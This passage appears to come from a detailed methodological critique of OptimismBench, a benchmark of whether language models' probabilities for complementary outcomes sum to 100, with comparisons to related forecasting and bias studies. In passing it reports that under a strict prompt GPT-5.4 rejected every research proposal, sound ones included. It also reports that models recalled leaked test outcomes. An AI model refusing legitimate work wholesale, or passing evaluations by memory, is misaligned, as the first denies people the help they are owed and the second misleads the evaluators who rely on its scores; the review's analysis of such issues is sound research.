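| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 |

Fourteen models had sums above 100 and two had sums below. Chance variation between scenarios is unlikely to explain this, because none of the 95% confidence intervals includes zero. For GPT-5.4, the interval runs from +8.2 to +11.8.

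The smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had higher Skews than their larger ones, but Mistral's had a lower one. Size also can't explain why Sonnet's Skew was further below zero than that of the larger Opus.

The widest gap between models was in the scenarios about health habits, where GPT-5.4-mini averaged +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2. The paper says that the models' answers to such a question differ by 30 percentage points, but that is the difference between the sums of two answers, so the average difference per answer is about 15 points.

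A separate comparison covered 17 models in English, Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, and no model's Skew changed sign between languages. The standard deviation was 7.2 points between models answering in the same language, but only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Gemma-4-31B (+0.9) and Qwen3-32B (−0.3), which were not in the main comparison, had a Skew close to zero in English. The paper calls directional bias universal across its 16 models, but these two results suggest that a large Skew isn't inevitable.

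### What the control rules out

The control rules out some simple explanations for the sums above 100. The models evidently used the scale from 0 to 100 correctly and accounted for the "not" in the negative questions. They also didn't add a few points to every answer.

The questions are very easy because the prompt tells models to use any statistics in the scenario. A model only has to copy the stated 25% admission rate, or subtract it from 100% when the question is about rejection. Success doesn't show that the model can update a rate or estimate one.

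An average Skew of zero wouldn't show that a model copied the stated rate. Suppose a model is told that a school admits 25% of applicants, and it answers 40% for admission and 60% for rejection. The answers add up to 100%, so the Skew is zero, but the first is 15 points too high and the second is 15 points too low. Cho and Koshiyama do report that the models gave the stated values, but anyone repeating the test should check this by calculating the signed error of each answer as well as the Skew.

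The control questions also differ from the main scenarios in ways other than the stated rate. One main scenario describes a student as well prepared but slightly nervous. A control question about a die has no such details, and few people would call rolling a 5 a success. The difference in Skew between the two sets could therefore come partly from the subject matter or the descriptive details. A closer comparison would keep the whole description of the student and add that 70% of the class usually passes.

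Cho and Koshiyama describe a series of questions that starts with no information about the rate, continues with hints such as "most applicants are rejected", and ends with an exact acceptance rate of 10%. They report no figures for the intermediate hints, so we don't know whether the sums approach 100 gradually as the information improves or only once the question contains a number to copy. This is worth knowing because someone asking a model for advice is more likely to know that a school is selective than to know its exact admission rate.

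The prompt also tells models to rely only on the information in the scenario. A model can easily do this when the question gives a rate, but not for the student's exam. The instruction makes the main scenarios somewhat artificial, but it probably doesn't explain the results, since the direction of the Skew stayed the same when the researchers shortened or lengthened the prompt.

### Which scenarios and answers counted

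The researchers chose the scenarios partly by looking at models' answers. If the sum of the two answers to a scenario differed from 100 by more than 20 points on average across the models, they reviewed its wording for differences between the positive and negative questions. This was sensible, because an awkward negative question could produce a misleading sum, but it meant that they used the quantity they wanted to measure to decide which scenarios to review. If most of the flagged scenarios had sums above 100, as the final results suggest, rewriting them would have reduced the average Skew.

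They also replaced scenarios on which the models' answers had a standard deviation below 3 points. Models therefore tend to disagree on the remaining scenarios, and the differences between models may be larger than on a random selection of everyday questions.

Finally, the researchers left out all answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals to estimate. These made up between 2% and 30% of a model's answers. Some may well have been refusals, like many of the 0.5s in the urn game. But the prompt defines 50 as "equally likely and unlikely", and the researchers had chosen uncertain scenarios, so 50 could also be a sincere estimate. A model that answers 50 to both questions is perfectly consistent, and the filter removes that evidence. The filter made little difference to the results, since putting the 50s back changed each model's Skew by at most 1.3 points and never changed its sign.

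### Before and after post-training

To test whether post-training causes the bias, Cho and Koshiyama gave the 60 scenarios to two versions of each of eleven open models, one from before post-training and one from after. The last column of the table shows how many of the earlier version's answers the researchers' software could read.

| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Readable answers before |
|---|---|---|---|
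| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | At least 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | At least 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 58–63% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 58–63% |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | At least 99% |
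| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 11% |

Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models and raised that of all four Llama models. The paper concludes that post-training "sets the sign of the bias", but the sign changed in only six of the eleven models, and one of those ended at −0.1. The paper also says that post-training compresses the bias in all five Qwen models, but Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B ended up further from zero than they started. The results support a narrower conclusion, that post-training can change the Skew a great deal and that the direction of the change differs between model families.

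Even this conclusion rests on few families. Only Qwen and Llama are represented by several models, while Gemma and Mistral have one each. Cho and Koshiyama calculate that if each change were equally likely to go up or down, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five Qwen models moving downwards, and a 1 in 16 chance of all four Llama models moving upwards. But models in the same family have similar training, so their results aren't independent. If one Llama model moves upwards, the others probably will too. The comparison also includes no Anthropic models, so it can't explain why Opus and Sonnet have negative Skews.

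Another problem is that some of the models, before post-training, often failed to answer in the required format. Each model should have given 1,200 answers (60 scenarios, two questions per scenario and ten attempts per question), but the software could read only about 127 of Mistral-Small-24B's. If the failures were random, only about 27 of the 60 scenarios would have at least one readable answer to each question.

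Cho and Koshiyama say that Llama's failures were formatting problems unrelated to whether the question was about a good or a bad outcome, which makes the failures less likely to have distorted the Skew. But a correctly formatted answer isn't necessarily a considered estimate. Llama-3.2-1B, which had a Skew of −33.7 before post-training, is very small and may have been able to do little more than follow the format.

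Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, avoided the formatting problem when they compared two Llama-3.1 models before and after post-training. Without giving any instructions, they had the models continue series of numbers from simulated epidemics that grew quickly and then declined. Post-training made the forecasting error at least ten times larger for 41% of the series in the 70B model and 63% in the 405B model. So post-training can strongly affect Llama's numerical forecasts even when formatting isn't an issue. But the worst errors were large overestimates of future infections, which don't suggest optimism. Merrill and colleagues also point out that post-training combines instruction-following, human preferences, safety and formatting, so a before-and-after comparison can't show which part caused a change.

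A model can also favour good outcomes before any post-training. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether machine-learning research proposals were methodologically sound, using reviewers' scores as the reference. Qwen3.5-35B approved about 81% of the weak proposals both before and after post-training. This fits with the two larger Qwen3 models in OptimismBench, which had Skews of +16.1 before post-training. The *SoundnessBench* result is a yes-or-no judgement by a single model, so it doesn't contradict the results in the table.

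### Warning the model about optimism

Cho and Koshiyama tried the simplest remedy for a model's optimism, which is to warn the model about it. They told GPT-5.4 in its prompt that AI systems often overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. The researchers say this removes only about a third of the model's Skew of +10.0, and conclude that a warning can't erase the bias.

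The figures don't support this calculation, because an average estimate and a Skew are on different scales. If both answers to a scenario fall by 3.5 points, their sum falls by 7 points, which is most of a Skew of 10. An average of 49.5 across both questions would also mean that the Skew was slightly negative before the warning, so the average may cover only some of the questions. To measure how well the warning worked, we would need separate averages for the answers about success and the answers about failure.

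Skew can also fail to show that a model has followed this particular warning. Suppose GPT-5.4 first gives 62% for success and 48% for failure. If it followed the warning literally, it would lower the first number and raise the second, perhaps to 57% and 53%. It would have become less optimistic, but the sum would still be 110 and the Skew still +10.

Stronger instructions can replace one error with another. With an ordinary prompt, the 12 models that Ho and colleagues tested approved 74% of the weak proposals and 92% of the sound ones. When the models were told to judge a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. A tester who looked only at the weak proposals would have missed the new error.

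### Adding evidence and changing the wording

Favourable sentences raised the two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. In the start-up example, the favourable sentence was that the company had kept several customers for multiple contract cycles, and the unfavourable one was that its expenses were growing almost as fast as its revenue. Estimates with the favourable and unfavourable sentences differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet.

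GPT-5.4's Skew remained positive and Sonnet's remained negative whichever sentence the researchers added. Cho and Koshiyama take this as a sign that the bias is stable, but we would expect the same result from any model that responds consistently to evidence. If a favourable sentence raises the probability of success by 14 points and lowers the probability of failure by the same amount, their sum doesn't change. The larger effect of the favourable sentences isn't clear evidence of optimism, because those sentences may have been more informative.

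OptimismBench also tests whether models correctly raise or lower their probabilities as each piece of evidence is added. Five models tested in English made 28% to 33% of these changes in the wrong direction, even though they copied every stated rate perfectly. On questions that tested for the error in the Linda problem, the same models made that error at most 10% of the time.

Other changes had little effect on Skew. It was almost the same whether a scenario was about "a person", "you" or a close friend, which suggests that the models weren't flattering the user. Making the models' word choices more random changed the Skew of the four models tested by at most 0.8 points.

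The way a tester reads the answers can matter much more. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B answered 480 pairs of questions, each a statement and its negation. When the researchers used the probabilities the model gave its first word, the two probabilities in a pair added up to about 26 points less than 100 on average. When they asked it to write the probabilities, the sums were about five points above 100. The same model would get a negative score with one method and a positive score with the other. OptimismBench avoids this problem in its own comparisons by using written numbers throughout, but its scores can't be compared with ones based on word probabilities.

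### When models recommend instead of estimate

A model that overestimates the chance of success might also recommend too many risky plans. In a smaller test, Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), across ten scenarios. They asked separately about an alternative, usually waiting or keeping to the current plan, and applied the Skew formula to the two ratings.

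The last column of the table shows the average of the two ratings, which follows from the Skew.

| Model | Skew when estimating | Skew when recommending | Average recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | +13.1 | −18.5 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 | −37.4 | 31 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 | −69.6 | 15 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +9.6 | −60.3 | 20 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | +5.1 | −24.1 | 38 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +5.0 | −13.2 | 43 |
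| Mistral Large | +12.2 | +5.5 | 53 |

The sign reversed for every model except Mistral Large. Cho and Koshiyama interpret this reversal as caution about taking action. However, a negative score means only that the two ratings add up to less than 100. A very cautious model that rated the action at 20 and the alternative at 80 would have a Skew of zero. Llama's average of 15 means that it tended to advise against both options.

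The ratings for acting and waiting can both reasonably be low, because recommendations don't have to add up to 100 as probabilities do. In one scenario, a council can approve a plan for bike lanes in its current form or shelve it for further study. Someone who thinks the council should approve an amended version would give both options a low rating. To measure caution, a tester should subtract the rating for acting from the rating for waiting.

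A model can have both a bias toward inaction and a separate bias toward rejecting whatever the question proposes. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found both in models' advice on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more than people did, and many tended to answer "no", so their advice could depend on how the question was worded. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version without post-training did not. A tendency to say "no" could help explain why Llama 3.3-70B gave low ratings to both options in OptimismBench.

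A third version of the test compared how much importance models gave to opportunities and to risks. All seven models scored between +16 and +42. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper describes ratings from 0 to 100, but the prompt it prints asks for three factors and whether each favours a good or a bad outcome.

Models can give inconsistent recommendations even when the question states the probability. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in healthcare, finance, careers and consumer rights. They stated the same probability in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not getting it. Seven models then had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

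The answer changed with the wording in 32% of cases. Most often, a model that was uncertain when given the chance of success said "no" when given the chance of failure. Very few answers switched between "yes" and "no". In a follow-up test, converting the probability to a standard form reduced the rate of changes from 34% to 7%. The models could probably have repeated the 60% without trouble, but their advice was still inconsistent.

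## What it means when two opposite probabilities do not sum to 100

The probabilities a model gives for two opposite outcomes add up to more than 100 when the model overclaims, meaning it gives too high a probability to whichever outcome the question asks about. OptimismBench treats a sum above 100 as a sign of optimism, but an optimist gives too high a probability to success and too low a probability to failure, and these errors cancel in the sum. A model that overclaims may be optimistic, pessimistic or neither.

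### What Skew measures

Let t be the true chance of success, b the model's lean towards good outcomes and a its overclaiming, all in percentage points. A lean towards good outcomes raises the answer about success and lowers the answer about failure, while overclaiming raises both:

success answer = t + b + a

failure answer = (100 − t) − b + a

Adding the two answers and subtracting 100 gives the Skew:

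Skew = 2a

Both t and b have cancelled. Half the difference between the answers keeps them and removes a:

(success answer − failure answer) / 2 = t + b − 50

A tester can therefore calculate a from the two answers alone, but needs to know t to find b. Adding 50 to the last line gives t + b, which is the average of the model's direct answer about success and the chance of success implied by its answer about failure. We can call this the average success estimate.

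The examples below show how Skew and optimism can come apart.

| Example | Success answer | Failure answer | Skew | Label under OptimismBench | Average success estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with a true rate of 60% | 80 | 20 | 0 | Neither | 80 |
| Opening example in the paper | 70 | 15 | −15 | Pessimistic | 77.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, averages | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic | 46.7 |

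In the invented example, the model overstates the chance of success by 20 points and understates the chance of failure by 20 points. It is very optimistic, but its Skew is zero.

Cho and Koshiyama open their paper with a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, and they describe the missing 15 points as a distortion. Their formula classes the model as pessimistic. Yet its answer about failure implies an 85% chance of success, higher than the 70% it gave directly. The two answers average to a 77.5% chance of success, so on average they are too pessimistic only if the true chance is higher than that.

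Haiku gave failure a higher average probability than success, but its positive Skew earns it the label "optimistic".

Once we know t, we can write any two answers in terms of a and b, so the equations hold however a model reaches its answers. A positive value of a therefore doesn't have to come from a general habit of overclaiming. Suppose an optimistic model adds 10 points to every answer about success and answers correctly about failure. Its Skew is +10. A pessimistic model that adds the 10 points to its answers about failure instead, and answers correctly about success, has the same Skew.

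Algebraically, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes would produce a positive Skew. This suggests that Cho and Koshiyama's paired questions do not separate that tendency from optimism, contrary to what they write.

### Six models compared again

Cho and Koshiyama published the average answers about success and failure for six models, based on fewer runs than their main results. The last column below is calculated from those averages.

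| Model | Success answer | Failure answer | Skew | Average success estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Skew spans about 21 points, from GPT-5.4-mini to Sonnet, but the average success estimates span only about 5. This is partly because Skew adds up the errors in two answers. Halving it gives a, which spans about 10 points. So the models differ about twice as much in overclaiming as in their average success estimates.

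The models judged the same scenarios, so t was nearly the same for all of them. (It varied slightly because leaving out answers of 50 affected some models more than others.) Differences between their average success estimates are therefore differences in b, so a tester can compare models without knowing t. Gemini Flash 3 leaned about five points further towards success than Gemini Pro 3.1. Sonnet, the one "pessimistic" model in the table, leaned slightly further towards success than Haiku and Gemini Pro, which both count as optimistic.

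Gaps of a point or less could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, Cho and Koshiyama report averages of 56.7 and 56.4 for GPT-5.4-mini, which would lower its average success estimate from 50.8 to 50.2.

We also can't tell from the comparison whether any of the models is optimistic. All six would be too optimistic by 6 to 11 points if the true chance of success in these scenarios averaged 40%, and too pessimistic by 9 to 14 points if it averaged 60%.

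### Why the benchmark of 50 matters

The same Skew can have different causes. To distinguish them, Cho and Koshiyama split it into two components that add up to the Skew. The good-side component is the average answer about success minus 50, and the bad-side component is the average answer about failure minus 50.

GPT-5.4-mini's errors are +7.3 for opportunities and +5.8 for risks. Cho and Koshiyama call this "compound overclaim" rather than directional optimism. Sonnet's errors are −6.6 and −1.1, which they interpret as underestimating opportunities while judging risks almost accurately.

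They define classical optimism as a positive good-side component and a negative bad-side component, and pessimism as the reverse. None of the six models is optimistic by that definition. Haiku and Gemini Pro are pessimistic by it, although their Skews are positive. The split therefore doesn't support calling most of these models optimistic.

The split also works only if the true rates average 50. Cho and Koshiyama describe 50 as the expected value under maximum uncertainty, but the true rates don't have to average 50. For example, most students as well prepared as the one facing the exam may well pass.

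Sonnet's average answers were 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure. How far off each one is depends on the true chance of success. If that averages 51%, Sonnet's answers about failure are right and its answers about success are almost 8 points too low, as Cho and Koshiyama suggest. If it averages 43%, the answers about success are right and Sonnet underestimates the risk of failure by about 8 points.

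Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that Skew measures how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not how close they are to the truth. They advise using its size to compare models, which is sensible as long as we treat it as a measure of consistency rather than optimism.

### The same pattern without good or bad outcomes

If optimism caused the sums above 100, they should disappear when neither outcome is good or bad. The pairs of statements and negations in *Beyond Calibration* can test this. They concerned 160 items, each with three possible labels, for example that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

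The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the correct probabilities must average 33.3% for the labels and 66.7% for their negations. Comparing the average stated probabilities with these values shows which answers caused the excess over 100%.

| | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, written probabilities |
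|---|---|---|
| Average error on "the label is X" | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Average error on "the label is not X" | +0.7 points | +4.6 points |
| Average sum of the pair, minus 100 | +5.4 points | +5.4 points |

Both models had an average excess of 5.4 points, about the same as Gemini Flash 3 in OptimismBench, even though neither had a good outcome to favour. A Skew of that size is therefore weak evidence of optimism. The excess came mostly from the plain statements for Jev and from the negated ones for Qwen, but the sum alone isn't enough to show this difference. OptimismBench tested different models, so this result doesn't rule out some one-sided optimism in a model like GPT-5.4-mini, which had a Skew of +13.1.

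Jev's paired probabilities exceeded 100% by the most on uncertain cases. They added up to about 113% on average when its answer to the plain question was within 20 points of 50%, and about 101% when that answer was at least 40 points away from 50%. OptimismBench deliberately uses scenarios in the middle of the scale, where Jev was least consistent.

Qwen's two written probabilities added up to within 10 points of 100 in 88% of pairs, but in 47 of the 480 pairs it gave more than 50% to both a statement and its negation. Its average does not show this variation between pairs. An average Skew could likewise come from a small error in every scenario or large errors in a few, so a tester should look at the individual pairs too.

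### Do people make the same error?

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews the evidence behind support theory, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's 1994 account of human probability judgements. When people separately judge the probabilities of two exactly opposite events, the sums vary but average 100%. For three or more events that together cover every possibility, the sums average more than 100%, and the excess grows with the number of events.

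Tversky and Koehler propose that splitting an event into parts draws attention to each part and makes it seem more likely. A person might put the chance of dying from disease at 60% but give probabilities for cancer, heart disease and all other diseases that add up to 75%. They separately assumed that the probabilities people give for two opposites add up to 100%.

Jev partly fits this pattern. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average and to more than 100% for 159 of the 160 items. Support theory also predicts that "the label is Y or Z" should seem more likely than "the label is not X", because it spells out the possibilities, but Jev gave it a probability 5 points lower on average. Nor does the theory explain why the probabilities of two opposites would add up to more than 100%, as they did for most models in OptimismBench.

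### Why random noise doesn't explain it

A model that is merely unreliable will often give a pair of probabilities that does not sum to 100, but many kinds of noise cancel out when the sums are averaged over many pairs.

Costello and Watts imagine someone who estimates a probability by counting remembered cases and misreads each one with probability d. Some cases in which the event happened get counted as cases in which it didn't, and the reverse. If the true share is P, the average estimate is:

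(1 − 2d) × P + d

With P at 80% and d at 10%, the average estimate is 74%. For the opposite event, P is 20% and the average estimate is 26%. Both estimates are too close to 50%, but they still add up to 100%. For three events that cover every possibility, the same noise gives an average total of 110%. This model therefore reproduces the main human findings without a separate assumption about opposites.

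In the earlier equations, this noise changes b and leaves a at zero. It would make a model look pessimistic about likely successes and optimistic about unlikely ones, and the Skew would not detect either effect.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer a related explanation for the incoherence they found in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They suggest that a model draws a few imaginary samples of an event and combines them with a prior. If the prior gives equal weight to "happens" and "doesn't happen", opposite probabilities again add up to 100% on average. If it gives more weight to "happens" for whichever event is in the question, the total is higher. For example, with ten samples and a prior equivalent to two extra cases of "happens" and one of "doesn't happen", the two answers would average 14/13 in total, or about 108%. Incoherence alone therefore doesn't explain a positive Skew, which requires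 something that pushes both answers in the same direction.

Zhu and Griffiths didn't measure that push directly, because they asked about combinations such as "cold and not rainy" but never about a single event and its negation. Freedman and Toni (2025) asked about claims and their negations in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. The sum of GPT-4o's two probabilities differed from 100% by more than 5 percentage points in 82% of pairs and by more than 15 points in 46%, even though each probability was an average of five answers. They reported only the size of each difference, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's totals were usually too high or too low.

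A language model can give opposite probabilities that sum to almost exactly 100%. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked GPT-5 to role-play 553 Americans who had estimated the chances of Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states in 2020. The sum of the people's probabilities for the two candidates differed from 100% by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 0.004 points for GPT-5.

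However, GPT-5's context included its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when it estimated one candidate's chances, any earlier answer about the rival was still in its context, and it could subtract that answer from 100. OptimismBench presents its questions separately, which makes consistency much harder. The near-perfect totals show that GPT-5 can follow the rule that opposite probabilities sum to 100, but they don't show that its Skew would be zero.

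### Habits of answering yes or no

Another possible cause is a tendency to agree with the question. Survey respondents are known to do this, but several studies have found the opposite tendency in language models.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models from 2024 and early 2025 the same questions about legal texts, worded in different ways. In English, changing a choice such as "valid or void?" to "Is this clause valid?" made every model choose the second option, here "void", more often. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" in English, whether it signals agreement or disagreement.

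Judging by the published counts, when the models were asked whether they disagreed with a statement, they seem to have been rejecting the statement rather than favouring a word. With the neutral English questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option, such as "valid", 2,915 times out of 3,394. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" also means "valid", so a consistent model would have answered "no" about 2,915 times. Llama did so only 1,390 times. Braun counts this as an increase because he compares it with the 479 times Llama chose the opposite option in the neutral version. All five models said "no" less often to this question than their neutral answers implied. A preference for the first option in the neutral version could also contribute to this gap.

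*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also links the tendency to how a question is asked. It defines negative bias as answering negatively more often in a yes-or-no format than in a multiple-choice format that tests the same knowledge.

If models carried this habit over to probabilities, both answers in a complement pair would be too low and the Skew would be negative. Llama 3.3-70B, one of Braun's five models, instead has a Skew of +13.1.

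Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) ran a larger study that allows a better comparison. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, they asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from sentences containing words such as "probably" and "might". They measured each model's lean towards "yes" as its accuracy when "yes" was correct minus its accuracy when "no" was correct. Eleven of the models also appear in OptimismBench, in either the main results or the additional comparisons.

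| Model | Lean towards "yes" (points) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −34 | +13.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −32 | +6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +10 | −7.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −20 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −17 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | −39 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +28 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | −57 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +53 | −21.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3 | +21.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −51 | +18.7 |

Models that lean towards "yes" don't consistently have a positive Skew. GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Sonnet each lean one way on one test and the opposite way on the other. The tasks are very different, since Hasan and colleagues wanted an immediate one-word answer where possible, while OptimismBench requires a number and a reason. But the comparison shows that a tester can't predict a model's overclaiming from its tendency to say "yes" or "no".

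The wording of a negative question can matter more than the habit. When Hasan and colleagues asked questions using "incorrect" or "invalid", Sonnet answered "yes" 24% of the time. When they used "not correct" or "not valid", which mean the same thing, it answered "yes" 85% of the time. "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement, which may explain the difference. OptimismBench's question about the chance that a student "does not pass" is less ambiguous, but its wording could still affect the answer. A tester could check this by also asking for the chance that the student "fails".

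### Correcting for overclaiming

Measuring a model's overclaiming on neutral questions and subtracting it from its answers about success is unlikely to work well, because biases of this kind depend on the questions. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, corrected 12 open models' preferences for particular answers, such as "no". They measured the average log-probability a model gave each option on a small balanced set of questions, then subtracted those averages from its log-probabilities on the remaining questions. The method worked well within one dataset. When they applied a correction to another dataset, it kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 22% of cases. For another model or another style of prompt, the figure was 10%.

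Skew varies between scenarios as well as between models. In OptimismBench, differences between models account for about 35% of the variation in skew and differences between scenarios for about 24%, so a single correction for each model would often be wrong for a particular scenario.

Averaging the two answers to the same scenario avoids this problem because a cancels, whatever its size. GPT-5.4 gave the exam a 72% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure, which implies an 80% chance of success, so the average estimate is (72 + 80) / 2, or 76%. This estimate still contains b, and only the results of similar students could show whether the estimate is too high.

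## Open questions whose answers later became known

It takes the exam results of many similar students, not just one, to show whether a 76% chance of passing was too high. If a model gives 100 of them an average chance of 76% and 70 pass, its answers were six points too high on average. The results provide a rough estimate of the true rate, which OptimismBench's scenarios lack. The estimate is rough because luck alone would typically move the number of passes in a group of 100 by four or five.

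### Forecasts that were too high

Spiro collected 568 yes-or-no questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) read each question with its background and gave the probability that the event would happen. The average signed errors (stated probability minus outcome) were +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude and +0.140 for Gemini. GPT-4o's average probability was therefore about 12 percentage points higher than the share of events that happened. With 568 separate questions, chance would typically account for at most two points of that gap.

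The models may have made these errors because they misjudged the events or because they leaned towards "yes". Asking for the chance that each event would not happen as well would have separated these explanations, but Spiro asked only for the chance that it would. The errors don't show that the models were optimistic, because forecasting questions can be about bad events, such as epidemics, as well as good ones, such as peace agreements.

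Averaged over the three models, the error was +25 points for questions about technology, +17 for society, +12 for health, +8 for economics and +7 for geopolitics. If the models had added the same amount to every answer, these errors would have been similar. The differences are weak evidence that the models misjudged technology in particular, because the technology figure comes from only 24 questions and overclaiming can also vary with the question.

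The sign of the error also depends on how the tester chose the questions. A prompt in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) states that most forecasting questions of its kind resolve "no". On such a set, a model that knows little and stays near 50% will have a positive signed error. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that questions written from news articles tend to describe things that happened, in so much detail that any reasonable forecaster would have expected a "no". A sensible model will have a negative signed error on those questions. Before calling either model biased, a tester should compare its average answer with the share of "yes" outcomes and ask whether a forecaster could have known that share in advance.

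### Human forecasts as a substitute for outcomes

Some researchers compare models' forecasts with those of human forecasters instead of with outcomes. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, argue that scoring forecasts against the final outcome penalises sensible uncertainty, since a forecaster who gave an unlikely event a 10% chance looks badly wrong if it happens. This is a good reason not to judge a single forecast by its outcome, but over hundreds of questions these errors average out. Comparing models with human forecasters also hides any error the two share.

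On Spiro's technology questions, the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before ChatGPT's release were 25 points too high on average, the same as the models' average error. The models would therefore have looked almost unbiased if they had been compared with the crowd's forecasts instead of the actual outcomes.

When one outcome is very rare, a tester may have to compare a model's probabilities with a substitute for the outcomes, such as market prices. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) examined prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events. Only three of 65 markets on whether territory would change hands in the war in Ukraine resolved "yes", too few to measure the models' errors directly. Relative to market prices, the models leaned towards capture by 2.0 points without any news and by 3.4 points after reading English-language news. But the market prices themselves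 were 3.5 points too high on average.

### When the model may already know the answer

A model can score well on past events by remembering what happened. Spiro treated a question as probably leaked if all three models gave probabilities above 95% or below 5% and were right. This rule flagged 154 questions, or 27%. Without them, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242 and Claude's from 0.161 to 0.212. These new scores probably understate the models' accuracy, because some of the flagged questions may just have been easy, and the rule keeps questions that the models answered just as confidently but got wrong.

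Leakage may also have hidden part of the signed error. Under Spiro's rule, no answer to a flagged question was off by more than five points, so nearly all of the signed error came from the other 414 questions. Averaged over those alone, it would be about 16 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude and 19 for Gemini. These figures are approximate, partly because the published Brier scores don't quite fit the rule. Spiro argues more generally that the measured bias should be an underestimate, because a leaked answer pushes a forecast towards the truth, whether that is up or down.

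That argument assumes that models recall outcomes correctly. Fezzi (2026) tested this assumption in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, using 675 late-stage cancer trials, of which 75.4% had run to completion and the rest had stopped early. Fezzi gave four models a description of each trial's design without its title, registry number or size. Claude Opus 5.5 supplied the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, and the lowest rate among the four models was 43%. Registry numbers are impossible to guess, so the models must have recognised those trials.

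The definite outcomes that the models reported from memory were correct 72% to 87% of the time, but the errors ran in one direction, with finished trials reported as stopped. Of the trials that Claude remembered as stopped, 30% had finished, compared with 53% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Such errors would lower a model's average forecast of completion, so leakage can create a signed error as well as hide one.

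The wording of a question can also reveal its answer. For a trial that has ended, the number of patients listed in a trial registry is the number who actually enrolled, not the number planned. Trials that stop early have often enrolled few patients. Their median was 96, compared with 296 for completed trials. A tester who copies the current record into a question therefore includes a strong clue about whether the trial stopped early.

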